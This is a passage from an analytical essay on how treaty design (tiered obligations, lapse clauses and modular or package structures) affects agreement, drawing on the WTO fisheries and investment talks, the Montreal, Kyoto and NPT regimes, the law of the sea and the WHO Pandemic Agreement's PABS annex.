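These percentages rely on governments' own reports and are probably too high. In *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, compared these reports with more detailed national records. In 77% of cases, countries had done less than they had told the WTO. The flexible timetable clearly increased participation. Its effect on depth is harder to judge, partly because a country gains from faster customs whatever its neighbours do, and many would have made some of these reforms anyway.

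### Half a fisheries agreement

WTO members had been discussing subsidies to fishing fleets since 2001 when they adopted the Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies on 17 June 2022. It prohibits support for illegal or unreported fishing, for fishing overfished stocks (unless the support helps the stocks recover), and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Members reached agreement by leaving out the hardest part, the broader subsidies for fuel, boats and equipment that let fleets catch more fish than the sea can replace.

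South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025) criticises the agreement as both too strong and too weak. It says the agreement's reporting requirements may burden poor countries, while countries that pay the largest subsidies keep much of their freedom. Lee and Reinert (2025) are more favourable in *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*, calling the agreement historic despite "a few significant weaknesses".

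The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, by which time 112 countries had joined, according to AP's *WTO global agreement aimed at reducing overfishing takes effect*. Article 12 gives members four years from that date to adopt "comprehensive disciplines", meaning the rules the agreement left out. If they don't, the agreement ends unless the WTO's General Council, in which every member has a seat, decides otherwise.

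Normally a member that wants to end an agreement needs everyone else's consent. Under this clause, members that want to keep the agreement will need a decision of the General Council in September 2029, and by custom a single member can block it.

If a weak agreement lapses unless the parties strengthen it, it cannot become a permanent substitute for a strong one, which appeals to a state that fears lock-in. But the state also risks losing the weak agreement. In the two-period example, accepting a weak text was worth 4.52 to the ambitious state if the chance of strengthening, r, was 0.1. With a lapse clause, accepting is worth only 2 + 0.9 × 10r, or 2 + 9r. The clause therefore has to raise r from 0.1 to at least 0.28 for accepting to be worth as much as before.

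The clause can do that only by putting pressure on the governments that oppose the second half, and that pressure may be weak. A government that dislikes the missing rules more than it values the existing ones can let the deadline pass. The clause works better on governments that want to keep the first half and object only to details of the second.

Those details are contentious. Third World Network reports complaints that the draft rules for the second half are "asymmetrical". India has argued in past talks that developing countries should be exempt for 25 years, while countries with fleets that fish far from home should stop subsidising those fleets for the same period. It finds the draft too strict for poor countries and too lenient for the biggest subsidisers. Members had not agreed on the second half when ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. At the meeting, India's commerce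 minister, Piyush Goyal, backed a draft decision on fisheries but insisted that further rules protect livelihoods as well as fish, according to India Shipping News' *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026* (2026).

### Yaoundé and the agreements among willing members

Ministers left Yaoundé without a joint declaration or a deal on their main priorities. One failure was a clear case of opposition from both sides. WTO members had banned customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads and streamed films, since 1998, renewing the ban every few years. The United States wanted a long or permanent extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). The United States refused the short extension and the ban expired, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

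The two-year ban on offer would have been better for American technology companies than no ban. The US government may have thought that frequent renewals gave other countries too much leverage, or that it could get the same promise from each country separately.

In principle, members can avoid such deadlocks by making an agreement that binds only those who join it. Annex 4 of the WTO's founding agreement contains such agreements, including one on government purchasing. But adding another requires the consensus of all members, so a country can block an agreement that would not bind it.

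In Yaoundé, India opposed adding the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement to Annex 4. The agreement would make it easier for foreign investors to find out the rules and obtain permits, and 129 WTO members had joined it by then. India, South Africa and Türkiye had all opposed adding it in earlier years. IISD reports that Türkiye's minister withdrew the country's objection at the opening session, which left India as the only member still opposed.

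Geneva Watch (2026) counts 165 of 166 members in favour, while Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, puts support at about 130. The higher figure probably includes members that had not joined the agreement but did not object to it, which is all that consensus requires.

India objected mainly to the procedure. Its government said that adding the agreement could erode the WTO's basic principles, and that members should first settle legal safeguards for all agreements of this kind. India also has a practical reason to resist, because if willing members can write new rules whenever they like, India's consent matters less and it loses the leverage it used effectively in 2014. Countries that stay out may later come under pressure to accept rules they did not help write.

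Ajay Srivastava, a former Indian trade official, thinks India's block helped defend consensus, but warns in *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines* (2026) that India should avoid being seen to stand alone. The agreement's supporters issued a joint declaration at Yaoundé. In *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the declaration a significant step toward putting the agreement into practice. The supporters could apply the agreement among themselves, as the opponents of cluster munitions did with their ban, but without India's consent it would remain outside the WTO's treaty framework.

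## Can different obligations for different states bridge the split?

Supporters of the investment agreement can go ahead only by leaving India out. Another option is to include a reluctant state but ask less of it, using tiered obligations that set different duties within one agreement for different classes of states, activities or dates.

Suppose that rich countries cause 75% of a problem and poorer ones 25%. If the rich countries accept 6 on the 0-to-10 line and the poorer ones only 1, instead of everyone accepting 4, the average strictness, weighted by each group's share of the problem, rises from 4 to 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75. Ambitious states get a stronger treaty overall, while a poor country that found 4 too strong gets a lighter duty.

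The gain from tiers depends on how much of the problem poorer countries cause. If their share is b, the average is 6 − 5b, which falls below 4 once b passes 40%. Tiers also do nothing for a rich state that finds 6 too strong, and it may object even more if the lightly regulated countries are its competitors.

Negotiators can assign states to tiers in three ways. They can write a fixed list, as in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They can set a threshold on a measure such as consumption per person. Or they can let each state choose its own tier, as the WTO's customs agreement does.

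### Rival plans to protect the ozone layer

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics.

Rich countries first had to settle a dispute among themselves. In talks that failed in 1985, the Toronto Group, including the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries, proposed controls on CFCs in aerosol sprays. The European Community wanted to limit the capacity of CFC factories. Each side was proposing something it had largely done already. The United States had banned CFC sprays in 1978. The Community had capped its factories' capacity, but they were using only about 65% of it, so they could have raised output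 by more than half before reaching the limit.

The European Commission attacked the Toronto Group's plan as "a multi-option to disaster" in *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (Commission of the European Communities, 1985). Between 1976 and 1983, the main Western and Japanese producers' annual CFC sales for aerosols fell from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes, but their sales for other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000. If other uses kept growing by 3% a year and aerosol sales stayed level, total sales would reach 1.8 million tonnes in about 44 years. A complete ban on CFCs in aerosols would delay that by only about four years.

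The Commission was right about that, but its own plan was also weak. The Commission thought world output could safely grow to about a million tonnes a year. Three months later, in May 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Governments had not agreed on controls, so in March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which covered only research, monitoring and cooperation. Many people were disappointed, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

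Negotiators got past the dispute by limiting total production and total consumption instead of particular uses. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80. Both limits were needed because a limit on consumption alone would have allowed unlimited production for export, and a limit on production alone would have allowed unlimited imports.

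| Plan | Aerosols | All uses together | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Group, option 1 | Cut by 80% | No limit | No limit |
| Toronto Group, option 2 | Banned, except for essential uses | No limit | No limit |
| Toronto Group, option 3 | Cut by 70% | No limit | Capacity frozen |
| Toronto Group, option 4 | No separate limit | Cut by 20% | No limit |
| European Community | Cut by 30% | No limit | Capacity frozen |
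| Montreal Protocol (CFCs) | No separate limit | Frozen, then cut by 20% and 50% | Same cuts, with extra output allowed for poorer countries |

### How deep to cut

The size of the cuts also divided the American government. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency thought a 20% cut was in some ways "worse than no treaty at all", because it would give the false impression that governments had done enough. The Interior Department and others opposed a larger cut.

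In May 1987 President Reagan's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Cutting another 30% would save 78,700 more lives and also appeared to be worth the cost. Reagan approved the stronger position that June.

American companies had their own reason to accept a treaty. Without one, the courts would probably have forced the government to restrict CFCs at home, leaving foreign competitors free to use them.

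Other governments disagreed about how the second cut should be decided. According to the U.S. State Department's *Domestic Policy Council Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, the European Community and Japan wanted it to happen only if a majority later approved it. Canada, the Nordic countries and others wanted it to happen unless two thirds voted to stop it. The final text adopted the latter approach and made the cut even harder to stop by requiring that the two thirds also account for two thirds of members' consumption.

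The last disputes, on the night before adoption, were about participation. The European Community wanted to meet its limits jointly, and the Americans feared that some of its members would then ignore the protocol. New Zealand proposed a compromise that let the Community meet its limits jointly only if every member joined. The United States had also wanted the protocol to take effect only once countries responsible for 90% of the world's CFCs had joined, but settled for about two thirds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Impasse Broken; Formal Approval Due Today*.

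### A delay, trade limits and a fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year had a separate tier of obligations. They could delay each freeze and cut by ten years, provided they stayed under that level in the meantime.

That ceiling was generous. China had more than a billion people, so it could have used over 300,000 tonnes a year, about half of what the main Western and Japanese producers had sold in 1983. The high ceiling mattered little at first, because the United States and the Community accounted for about 75% of world production and consumption. But one estimate from the time was that China and India alone would account for a third of consumption by 2008.

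The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Within a year of its taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and they were later to ban products containing them. A non-member could avoid these bans if the members decided that it was meeting the protocol's limits.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds that the delay and the trade limits did not win over most developing countries. Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major users among them to join before the first amendments. The trade limits pressured countries that needed to import CFCs, but China and India could make their own and might have supplied other non-members.

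A U.S. State Department cable to American embassies in October 1987, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, reported that a senior Chinese environmental official was pleased with the terms for developing countries and gave every indication that China would sign and ratify. But China joined only after members agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries pay to replace ozone-depleting chemicals. India, which had sent a silent observer to Montreal, joined in 1992.

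The timing is good evidence that money mattered, because the delay had been on offer for almost three years before the fund existed. It isn't conclusive, since the scientific case for action also strengthened in those years.

Poorer countries have a real say in how the fund spends its money. They and rich countries each hold seven of the 14 seats on its governing committee, and a vote passes only with a majority of both groups. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million.

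### Tightening the rules, and what the delay cost

Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. At first, the two thirds also had to represent at least half of members' consumption of these chemicals. The American government had wanted a condition like this so that many small countries could not outvote the United States and the European Community. In 1990 members replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for majorities of both developed and developing countries.

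By 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol had replaced the rich countries' 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996. Adding new chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs in many products.

Every country has now ratified the protocol. It has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

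The ten-year delay gave developing countries a reason to use more before 1995, because their cuts were to start from their average consumption in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. They could also expect the fund to help them switch later. China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee refused to pay in such cases and stopped funding the conversion or closure of plants built after August 1995.

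Smugglers also carried CFCs from countries where production was still legal to countries that had banned it. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were the most valuable smuggled goods after drugs. DeSombre thinks a high American tax on CFCs did more to create this trade than the delay did. She also argues that the treaty would have been politically impossible without different dates for different countries.

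Several conditions made the ozone problem easier to solve than most. Twenty companies had about 90% of the world's capacity to produce the main CFCs, so governments had few factories to monitor. The countries most worried about ozone loss were also the main polluters, and they could cut most of the pollution by regulating their own firms. Companies that developed substitutes could profit from a worldwide ban.

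But good substitutes for most uses were not yet available when the talks began. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again in 1986, when it expected regulation. The treaty therefore helped bring about the substitutes, which were one of the conditions for its success.

### Kyoto's fixed lists

The UN climate convention of 1992 also divided countries into two groups. The first included the mostly rich members of the OECD, along with the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and the second included everyone else. In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed that their next treaty would place no new commitments on the second group.

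The US Senate objected on 25 July 1997, about four months before the negotiators met in Kyoto. It passed a resolution by 95 votes to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (U.S. Senate, 1997). *S. Res. 98* (U.S. Senate, 1997) called the exemption for developing countries "environmentally flawed" and said the treaty under discussion could seriously harm the American economy. It urged the United States not to sign any agreement that set new limits for rich countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing ones in the same period.

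This was the third pattern described earlier, in which one state finds a treaty too strict for itself and too lenient for others. The vote was unanimous even though the senators disagreed about climate policy. James Inhofe, a longtime opponent of climate regulation, voted yes, and so did John Kerry, who later helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement.

Negotiators in Kyoto kept the lists. According to the Congressional Record (1998), the United States and 39 other industrialised countries agreed to binding targets, and the American target was 7% below the 1990 level. Developing countries received none. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says this happened because the protocol breached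 the Senate's conditions. The resolution was not binding, but it left the protocol little chance of getting 67 votes. The expected cost might have defeated the protocol even if developing countries had not been exempt.

The senators were right that the balance of emissions would change. They expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the OECD "as early as 2015", and for carbon dioxide from energy this happened years sooner. China passed the United States as the largest emitter around 2006. This shift corresponds to b passing 40% in the example at the start of this section, where a tiered treaty that began as the stronger option becomes the weaker one.

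The Kyoto Protocol's lists of which countries had targets and which were exempt did not change as countries' emissions changed. Mexico and South Korea had both joined the OECD by the end of 1996, but they never received a target. This gave countries with targets less reason to renew them. Canada withdrew from the protocol, and Japan and Russia refused targets for its second period. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to let each country choose its own target.

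There was a fair case for starting with two groups, because rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and a person in India emitted a small fraction of what an American did. But that case supported a delay, or a threshold based on emissions per person, better than an exemption with no end. The Senate might have accepted a delay, since in 1988 it had approved the Montreal Protocol, which let developing countries delay their cuts. However, in 1997 the Senate set the condition that developing countries make commitments in the same period as rich ones, and cutting fossil fuels would cost far more than replacing CFCs.

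### Two classes of nuclear states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its 191 parties into two permanent classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament.

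India has never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory, because it lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before a cutoff date keep them and denies that right to everyone else. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. It made much the same complaint about the test ban in 1996.

India has faced fewer restrictions over time for staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 the United States agreed to cooperate with it on civil nuclear power, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, exempted it from their usual restrictions. Tariq Rauf, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2015), complained that such deals favour states outside the treaty to the detriment of its members. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits,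 by contrast, put states that stayed out at a disadvantage.

The parties review the NPT every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft because it called for a conference by March 2016 on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Rauf thought it misleading to assume that everyone else would have accepted the text. He wrote that some non-nuclear states found it "much too weak" on disarmament and were relieved that they no longer had to object themselves.

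Nobody can check this, because those states never had to choose. Elbahtimy (2026) similarly writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that disputes over the Middle East in 2015 and Ukraine in 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. Opposition from both sides may be more common than the public record shows, because a state that finds a text too weak can stay silent once another state has blocked it.

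The most recent review ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, so neither country had to block it formally.

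By then the five nuclear states had worked together to remove most of the specific disarmament commitments, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The first draft had criticised the expansion of nuclear arsenals and called for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, which expired in February 2026. It had also stated that the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The last version contained none of this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

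Viet said he had tried to "make everyone equally unhappy". Elbahtimy, who attended, thought many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether the draft passed. If so, weakening the text had reduced its support without satisfying Iran or the United States.

The treaty remains in force, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record on non-proliferation impressive. A country without nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours also do without them, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. That gives most members a reason to stay in the treaty's lower class even though they resent it.

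### When tiers hold

| Agreement | What decides a state's tier | How a state can change tier | What reluctant states gain by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Development status and consumption per person | The delay ends after ten years | Money, and trade in the chemicals |
| Kyoto Protocol | A fixed list | No date or threshold | Investment in some projects that cut emissions |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A nuclear test before 1967 | The five disarm, with no date set | Civil nuclear technology and their neighbours' restraint |
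| Trade Facilitation Agreement | Each developing country's choice | On dates the country sets, some of them conditional on help | Help with the costs |

Four cases can't show how much each feature matters, especially since Montreal combined most of the features with an unusually cheap solution. They do suggest that a tier should specify how states move out of it. Under Kyoto, rich countries had no assurance that their competitors would ever face limits, and this arrangement became harder to defend each year after 2001. The NPT shows that permanent tiers can last if members value what they already have. But its non-nuclear members have not been able to get the five nuclear-weapon states to accept a date for disarmament, and the parties have agreed on no new steps since 2010.

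Both groups also need to accept the criterion. Consumption per person suited poorer countries, because it reflected how little each of their citizens used. The ceiling and the ten-year limit suited rich countries, which feared that factories would move to "pollution havens". A country that tested a nuclear weapon after the 1967 cutoff has no comparable reason to accept that date. But governments can adjust their behaviour to measured thresholds, as some developing countries did by increasing their use of CFCs before 1997.

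Letting states choose their own tier avoids arguments over the criterion for assigning tiers, but it works best when states want the result for its own sake, as with faster customs clearance. If developing countries could have chosen their own dates for giving up CFCs, many would probably have chosen very late ones.

Payment and market access work on different holdouts. The ozone treaty's trade limits could press a country that had to import CFCs to join, while China and India, which could make their own, joined after being offered money through a fund. The United States at first opposed the fund because it feared that other treaties would copy it, and the later conventions on climate and biodiversity did. Neither inducement works if a state can get the same benefits without joining, as India did in 2008 when it gained access to nuclear technology while remaining outside the Non-Proliferation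 Treaty.

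## Can splitting a treaty into separate parts bridge the split?

Tiered obligations require more of some states than of others, while modular commitments let each state choose which parts of an agreement to join. A government that finds one part too strong can leave it out and accept the rest, while ambitious governments accept everything. Negotiators then don't have to weaken the text to keep the reluctant government in.

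### Four ways to divide a treaty

Negotiators can start with a general convention and add protocols with specific duties later, as they did for ozone. The Vienna Convention of 1985 put no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added them two and a half years later. A state that joins the convention can still refuse a protocol, as the United States did when it joined the UN climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol.

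States have less freedom when a treaty lets them choose among its parts but requires them to accept a minimum number. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members failed to agree on cluster munitions in 2011, began in 1980 with three protocols. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, which set fire to things or burn people. Article 4 of the convention requires a state that joins to accept "any two or more" of the protocols and allows it to add others at any time.

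MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has compulsory and optional annexes. Every member must accept Annex I, on oil, and Annex II, on harmful liquids that ships carry in bulk. According to the legal database i-law, a state may decline "any one or all" of Annexes III, IV and V, which cover packaged chemicals, sewage and garbage. Australia, the Bahamas and Belgium all declined them on joining, though Belgium said only that it did "not yet" accept them. Governments adopted the treaty in 1973, but in 1978 technical problems forced them to postpone even the compulsory Annex II so that the rules on oil could start sooner.

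Finally, a state can make a reservation, a declaration on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision. Each state decides for itself what to reserve, whereas in the other three methods negotiators decide where to divide the treaty. Israel joined the CCW in 1995 but declared that Article 7(4), which extends the treaty to some wars of national liberation, "will have no effect". Costa Rica joined MARPOL in November 2025 with a reservation to Article 16, on amendments, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships*. Approved amendments will take effect there when they count as lower-ranking protocols derived from the convention. Costa Rica therefore accepted the present rules but kept some control over later ones.

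### What states chose from the weapons menu

The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) lets states choose which of its protocols to accept. According to the United Nations' register of parties, about 90 of the 128 members have accepted all three original protocols and nearly 30 have accepted two. Together, the members have made about 87% of the acceptances open to them. Most states evidently did not use this choice to do the minimum.

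Two important military powers did use the choice of protocols to delay accepting one. France ratified the convention in 1988 but did not accept the protocol on incendiary weapons until 2002. The United States ratified in 1995 and accepted that protocol in 2009. If the convention had required all three protocols, both countries might have stayed out, or they might have accepted the incendiary weapons protocol sooner. The register doesn't show which would have happened. It also records only what states promised, not how well they kept those promises.

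The minimum of two protocols was also easier to meet than it looks. Governments gave up almost nothing by accepting Protocol I, because armies did not rely on the weapons it bans, so they needed to accept only one more. The CCW now has five protocols, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, so the minimum has fallen from two thirds of the original protocols to two fifths of the current ones. Negotiators who expect to add parts to a treaty could set the minimum as a share of the parts, or name the ones that every state must accept.

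When China signed in 1981, it objected to the mines protocol as both too weak and too strong. Its statement said that the protocol did not strictly limit an aggressor's use of mines on its victim's territory, and did not adequately protect the victim's right to defend itself "by all necessary means". China accepted all three protocols, even though no choice among them could give it the stricter rules for attackers and looser rules for defenders that it wanted.

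Letting states choose which parts of a treaty to join doesn't help with rules that have to apply to every member. West Germany had proposed a committee of experts to check the facts when one member accused another of a violation. The negotiators left it out of the convention, which France and Italy regretted. China complained that the lack of verification weakened the convention's binding force.

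Even when a treaty is split into optional protocols, its members must still agree on which protocols to offer. A CCW member can decline to join a new protocol, but it can also stop everyone else from adopting one, as happened with cluster munitions. The same consensus rule applies to the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons.

### When staying out gives no relief

In 1997 governments added a sixth annex to MARPOL, also optional, on air pollution from ships. They have since tried to use it to cut greenhouse gases. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" that combined a marine fuel standard with a price on emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption that October, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*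 (2026).

A government that dislikes these rules could in principle stay out of Annex VI, but this would give it little relief, because MARPOL bars its members from treating the ships of non-members more favourably than their own. A tanker from a country outside the annex would still have to meet the rules in the ports of countries inside it. The country would also give up its vote. Qatar joined Annex VI in September 2026, which gave it voting rights on the framework's adoption, according to ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026).

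Another IMO session ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote on the framework (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members agreed only on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, said that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and certification. Carbon Brief describes the new text as weaker than the measures countries had agreed in 2025.

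Negotiators could try to split the framework. The main dispute is over the compulsory price, which the European Union and some Pacific island states support and the United States has proposed replacing with a voluntary reward scheme. A fuel standard without a price might pass, but poorer countries would gain less from it, because some of the money raised by the price would have gone to them.

### The law of the sea, in parts and as a whole

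Governments have tried both methods on the law of the sea, which covers who may sail, fish and drill where. In 1958, 86 states met in Geneva and divided the subject into four conventions and an optional protocol on disputes. Each convention needed 22 members to take effect. The International Law Commission's *Law of the sea* gives the dates and later membership.

| Part | Took effect | Members by October 2003 |
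|---|---|---|
| High seas | September 1962 | 62 |
| Continental shelf | June 1964 | 57 |
| Territorial sea | September 1964 | 51 |
| Fishing and conservation | March 1966 | 37 |
| Optional protocol on disputes | September 1962 | 37 |

States were more willing to join the parts that gave them something than the parts that restrained them. Fifty-seven states joined the convention on the continental shelf, which gave coastal states rights over minerals under the seabed. Only 37 joined the convention on conserving fish, and only 37 accepted the protocol, which let one member take another to court.

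None of the conventions settled the most contested question, how far from shore a country's territorial sea extends, because governments could not agree. They held a second conference on that question and on fishing limits in 1960, but it also failed, although one proposal fell just one vote short. By then governments already had the four conventions, so a state that disliked a proposed limit could reject it without losing them.

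The main danger of splitting a treaty is that states join the parts that require little of them and the contested part never comes about. The membership figures somewhat exaggerate this danger, because many countries became independent after 1958 and distrusted rules that the maritime powers had largely written. Treves, in *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, says most of these new states never joined.

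The next conference, which opened in 1973, took the opposite approach and negotiated a package deal. One convention covered every subject, and governments tried to agree on the whole by consensus. This let states accept losses on some subjects in return for gains on others, as the WTO's single undertaking later did. Coastal states got control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and the naval powers got a right of passage through straits. The package also set the limit of the territorial sea at 12 nautical miles, 24 years after the 1958 conference failed to agree on one. With narrow exceptions, the convention forbids reservations, which would let a state keep its gains and opt out of its concessions.

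But the package nearly failed over mining of the deep seabed, which poorer countries wanted an international authority to control. The United States under President Reagan rejected that part, and in April 1982 governments gave up on consensus and passed the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Most rich countries stayed out until 1994, when an additional agreement rewrote the mining rules. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) report that industrialised countries won looser limits on production and more weight in the authority's decisions. The convention had 143 members by October 2003 and 154 by July 2008, though the United States has never joined.

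### Which parts belong together

James Sebenius, who studied these talks at Harvard, thought climate negotiators should not copy them. In a 1991 article he identified four features that "virtually guaranteed" that the sea talks would be long: nearly universal participation, decisions by consensus, a comprehensive agenda and a single package. The blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011) quotes the passage and observes that the climate talks later adopted all four.

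Sebenius was mainly concerned with blocking coalitions, groups of opponents strong enough to defeat a deal. A package can unite people who object to different things. Suppose a treaty has three parts and needs the support of two thirds of states, and a different 15% of states strongly opposes each part. Each part would pass on its own with 85%. But if all three are in one treaty, and each group would rather lose the whole treaty than accept the part it opposes, 45% vote no and the treaty fails.

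A participant in an off-the-record meeting at Harvard in March 1991 made a similar criticism. The Belfer Center's *Negotiating a Global Climate Change Agreement* (1991) summarises the participant's view that the sea talks made the deal "hostage to the most intransigent party on the most difficult issue". But the same participant explained that governments had chosen a package because earlier conferences with separate agendas had encouraged each country to sign only the parts it liked.

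Splitting a treaty can destroy a bargain between states that want different things. For example, a coastal state wants control over fish and minerals near its shore, while a naval state wants free passage for its ships. The numbers are what each state gains or loses from each part of the treaty.

| | Resource zones | Free passage | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal state | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Naval state | −2 | +5 | +3 |

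If the two states vote on each issue separately, the naval state rejects resource zones and the coastal state rejects free passage, but both accept the two as a package. A modular treaty would do no better than separate votes, because the coastal state would join only the part on zones and the naval state only the part on passage. Neither would get the promise it needed from the other.

If negotiators add rules on seabed mining worth 2 to the coastal state and −4 to the naval state, the coastal state's total rises to 5 but the naval state's falls to −1, so the naval state refuses the package. Negotiators can then remove the mining rules, which returns both states to 3, or rewrite them, as governments did in 1994. If the revised rules are worth 1 to the coastal state and −1 to the naval state, the totals are 4 and 2, and both accept.

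Removing part of a treaty can turn a state against it. Suppose the coastal state values the resource zones at only 1. Its total is then 1 with the original mining rules and 1 − 2 = −1 without them, so it refuses any treaty that omits mining. The naval state refuses any treaty that includes the original mining rules. Splitting the treaty has then produced opposition from both sides, and only rewriting the mining rules can help.

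Practical advice on negotiation often overlooks the conflict between splitting up a problem and trading concessions across issues. Spector (1992), in *International Environmental Negotiation*, summarises lessons from eight environmental negotiations. It recommends breaking a problem into manageable parts, because trying to solve everything at once is "a formula for delay". It also recommends conceding on issues that matter little to one's own side in return for gains on those that matter more. Both suggestions are sensible, but negotiators who divide a problem too finely will have nothing left to trade.

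The Montreal Protocol covered only one environmental problem, so few outsiders had a reason to oppose it. Its members still found a trade within that subject in 1990, when they exchanged money for participation. But a trade also requires states to care about different things. In the plastics talks, it is unclear what the ambitious states could add to a package that would persuade the oil producers to accept a limit on production.

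### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

The most important current test of splitting is the Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports that its decision-making body, the World Health Assembly, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. To get it adopted, negotiators moved the hardest dispute into an annex that they would write later.

The annex concerns Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria with laboratories elsewhere. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from this material. Neither half alone appeals to every government. A country that finds a new virus may fear that it will hand over samples and then be among the last to get a vaccine, as many poorer countries were during the COVID-19 pandemic. Countries with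 large drug industries want the samples but worry about what their companies would owe.

Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly has adopted its annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 governments have ratified it. Negotiators handled the two texts in separate talks, but a state cannot accept the main text without the annex. With the sea conventions of 1958, by contrast, states accepted the ones they liked and left the others aside.

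That protects the bargaining power of poorer countries, but nothing in the agreement binds anyone yet. Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. In July they had two rival plans, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both plans include legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories that WHO would coordinate. They differ on where samples and data should be held, how existing genetic databases would fit in, and when the duty to share benefits should begin.

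Governments also disagree about how much to settle in the annex. It could contain complete standard contracts for drug companies, or only minimum requirements, with WHO negotiating each contract afterwards. More than 80 states, many of them African, had put forward draft contracts by December 2025. They have reason to worry about an annex with only minimum requirements, which would postpone part of the dispute again. Once countries were sharing samples under the annex, they would have less to withhold if a company offered poor terms.

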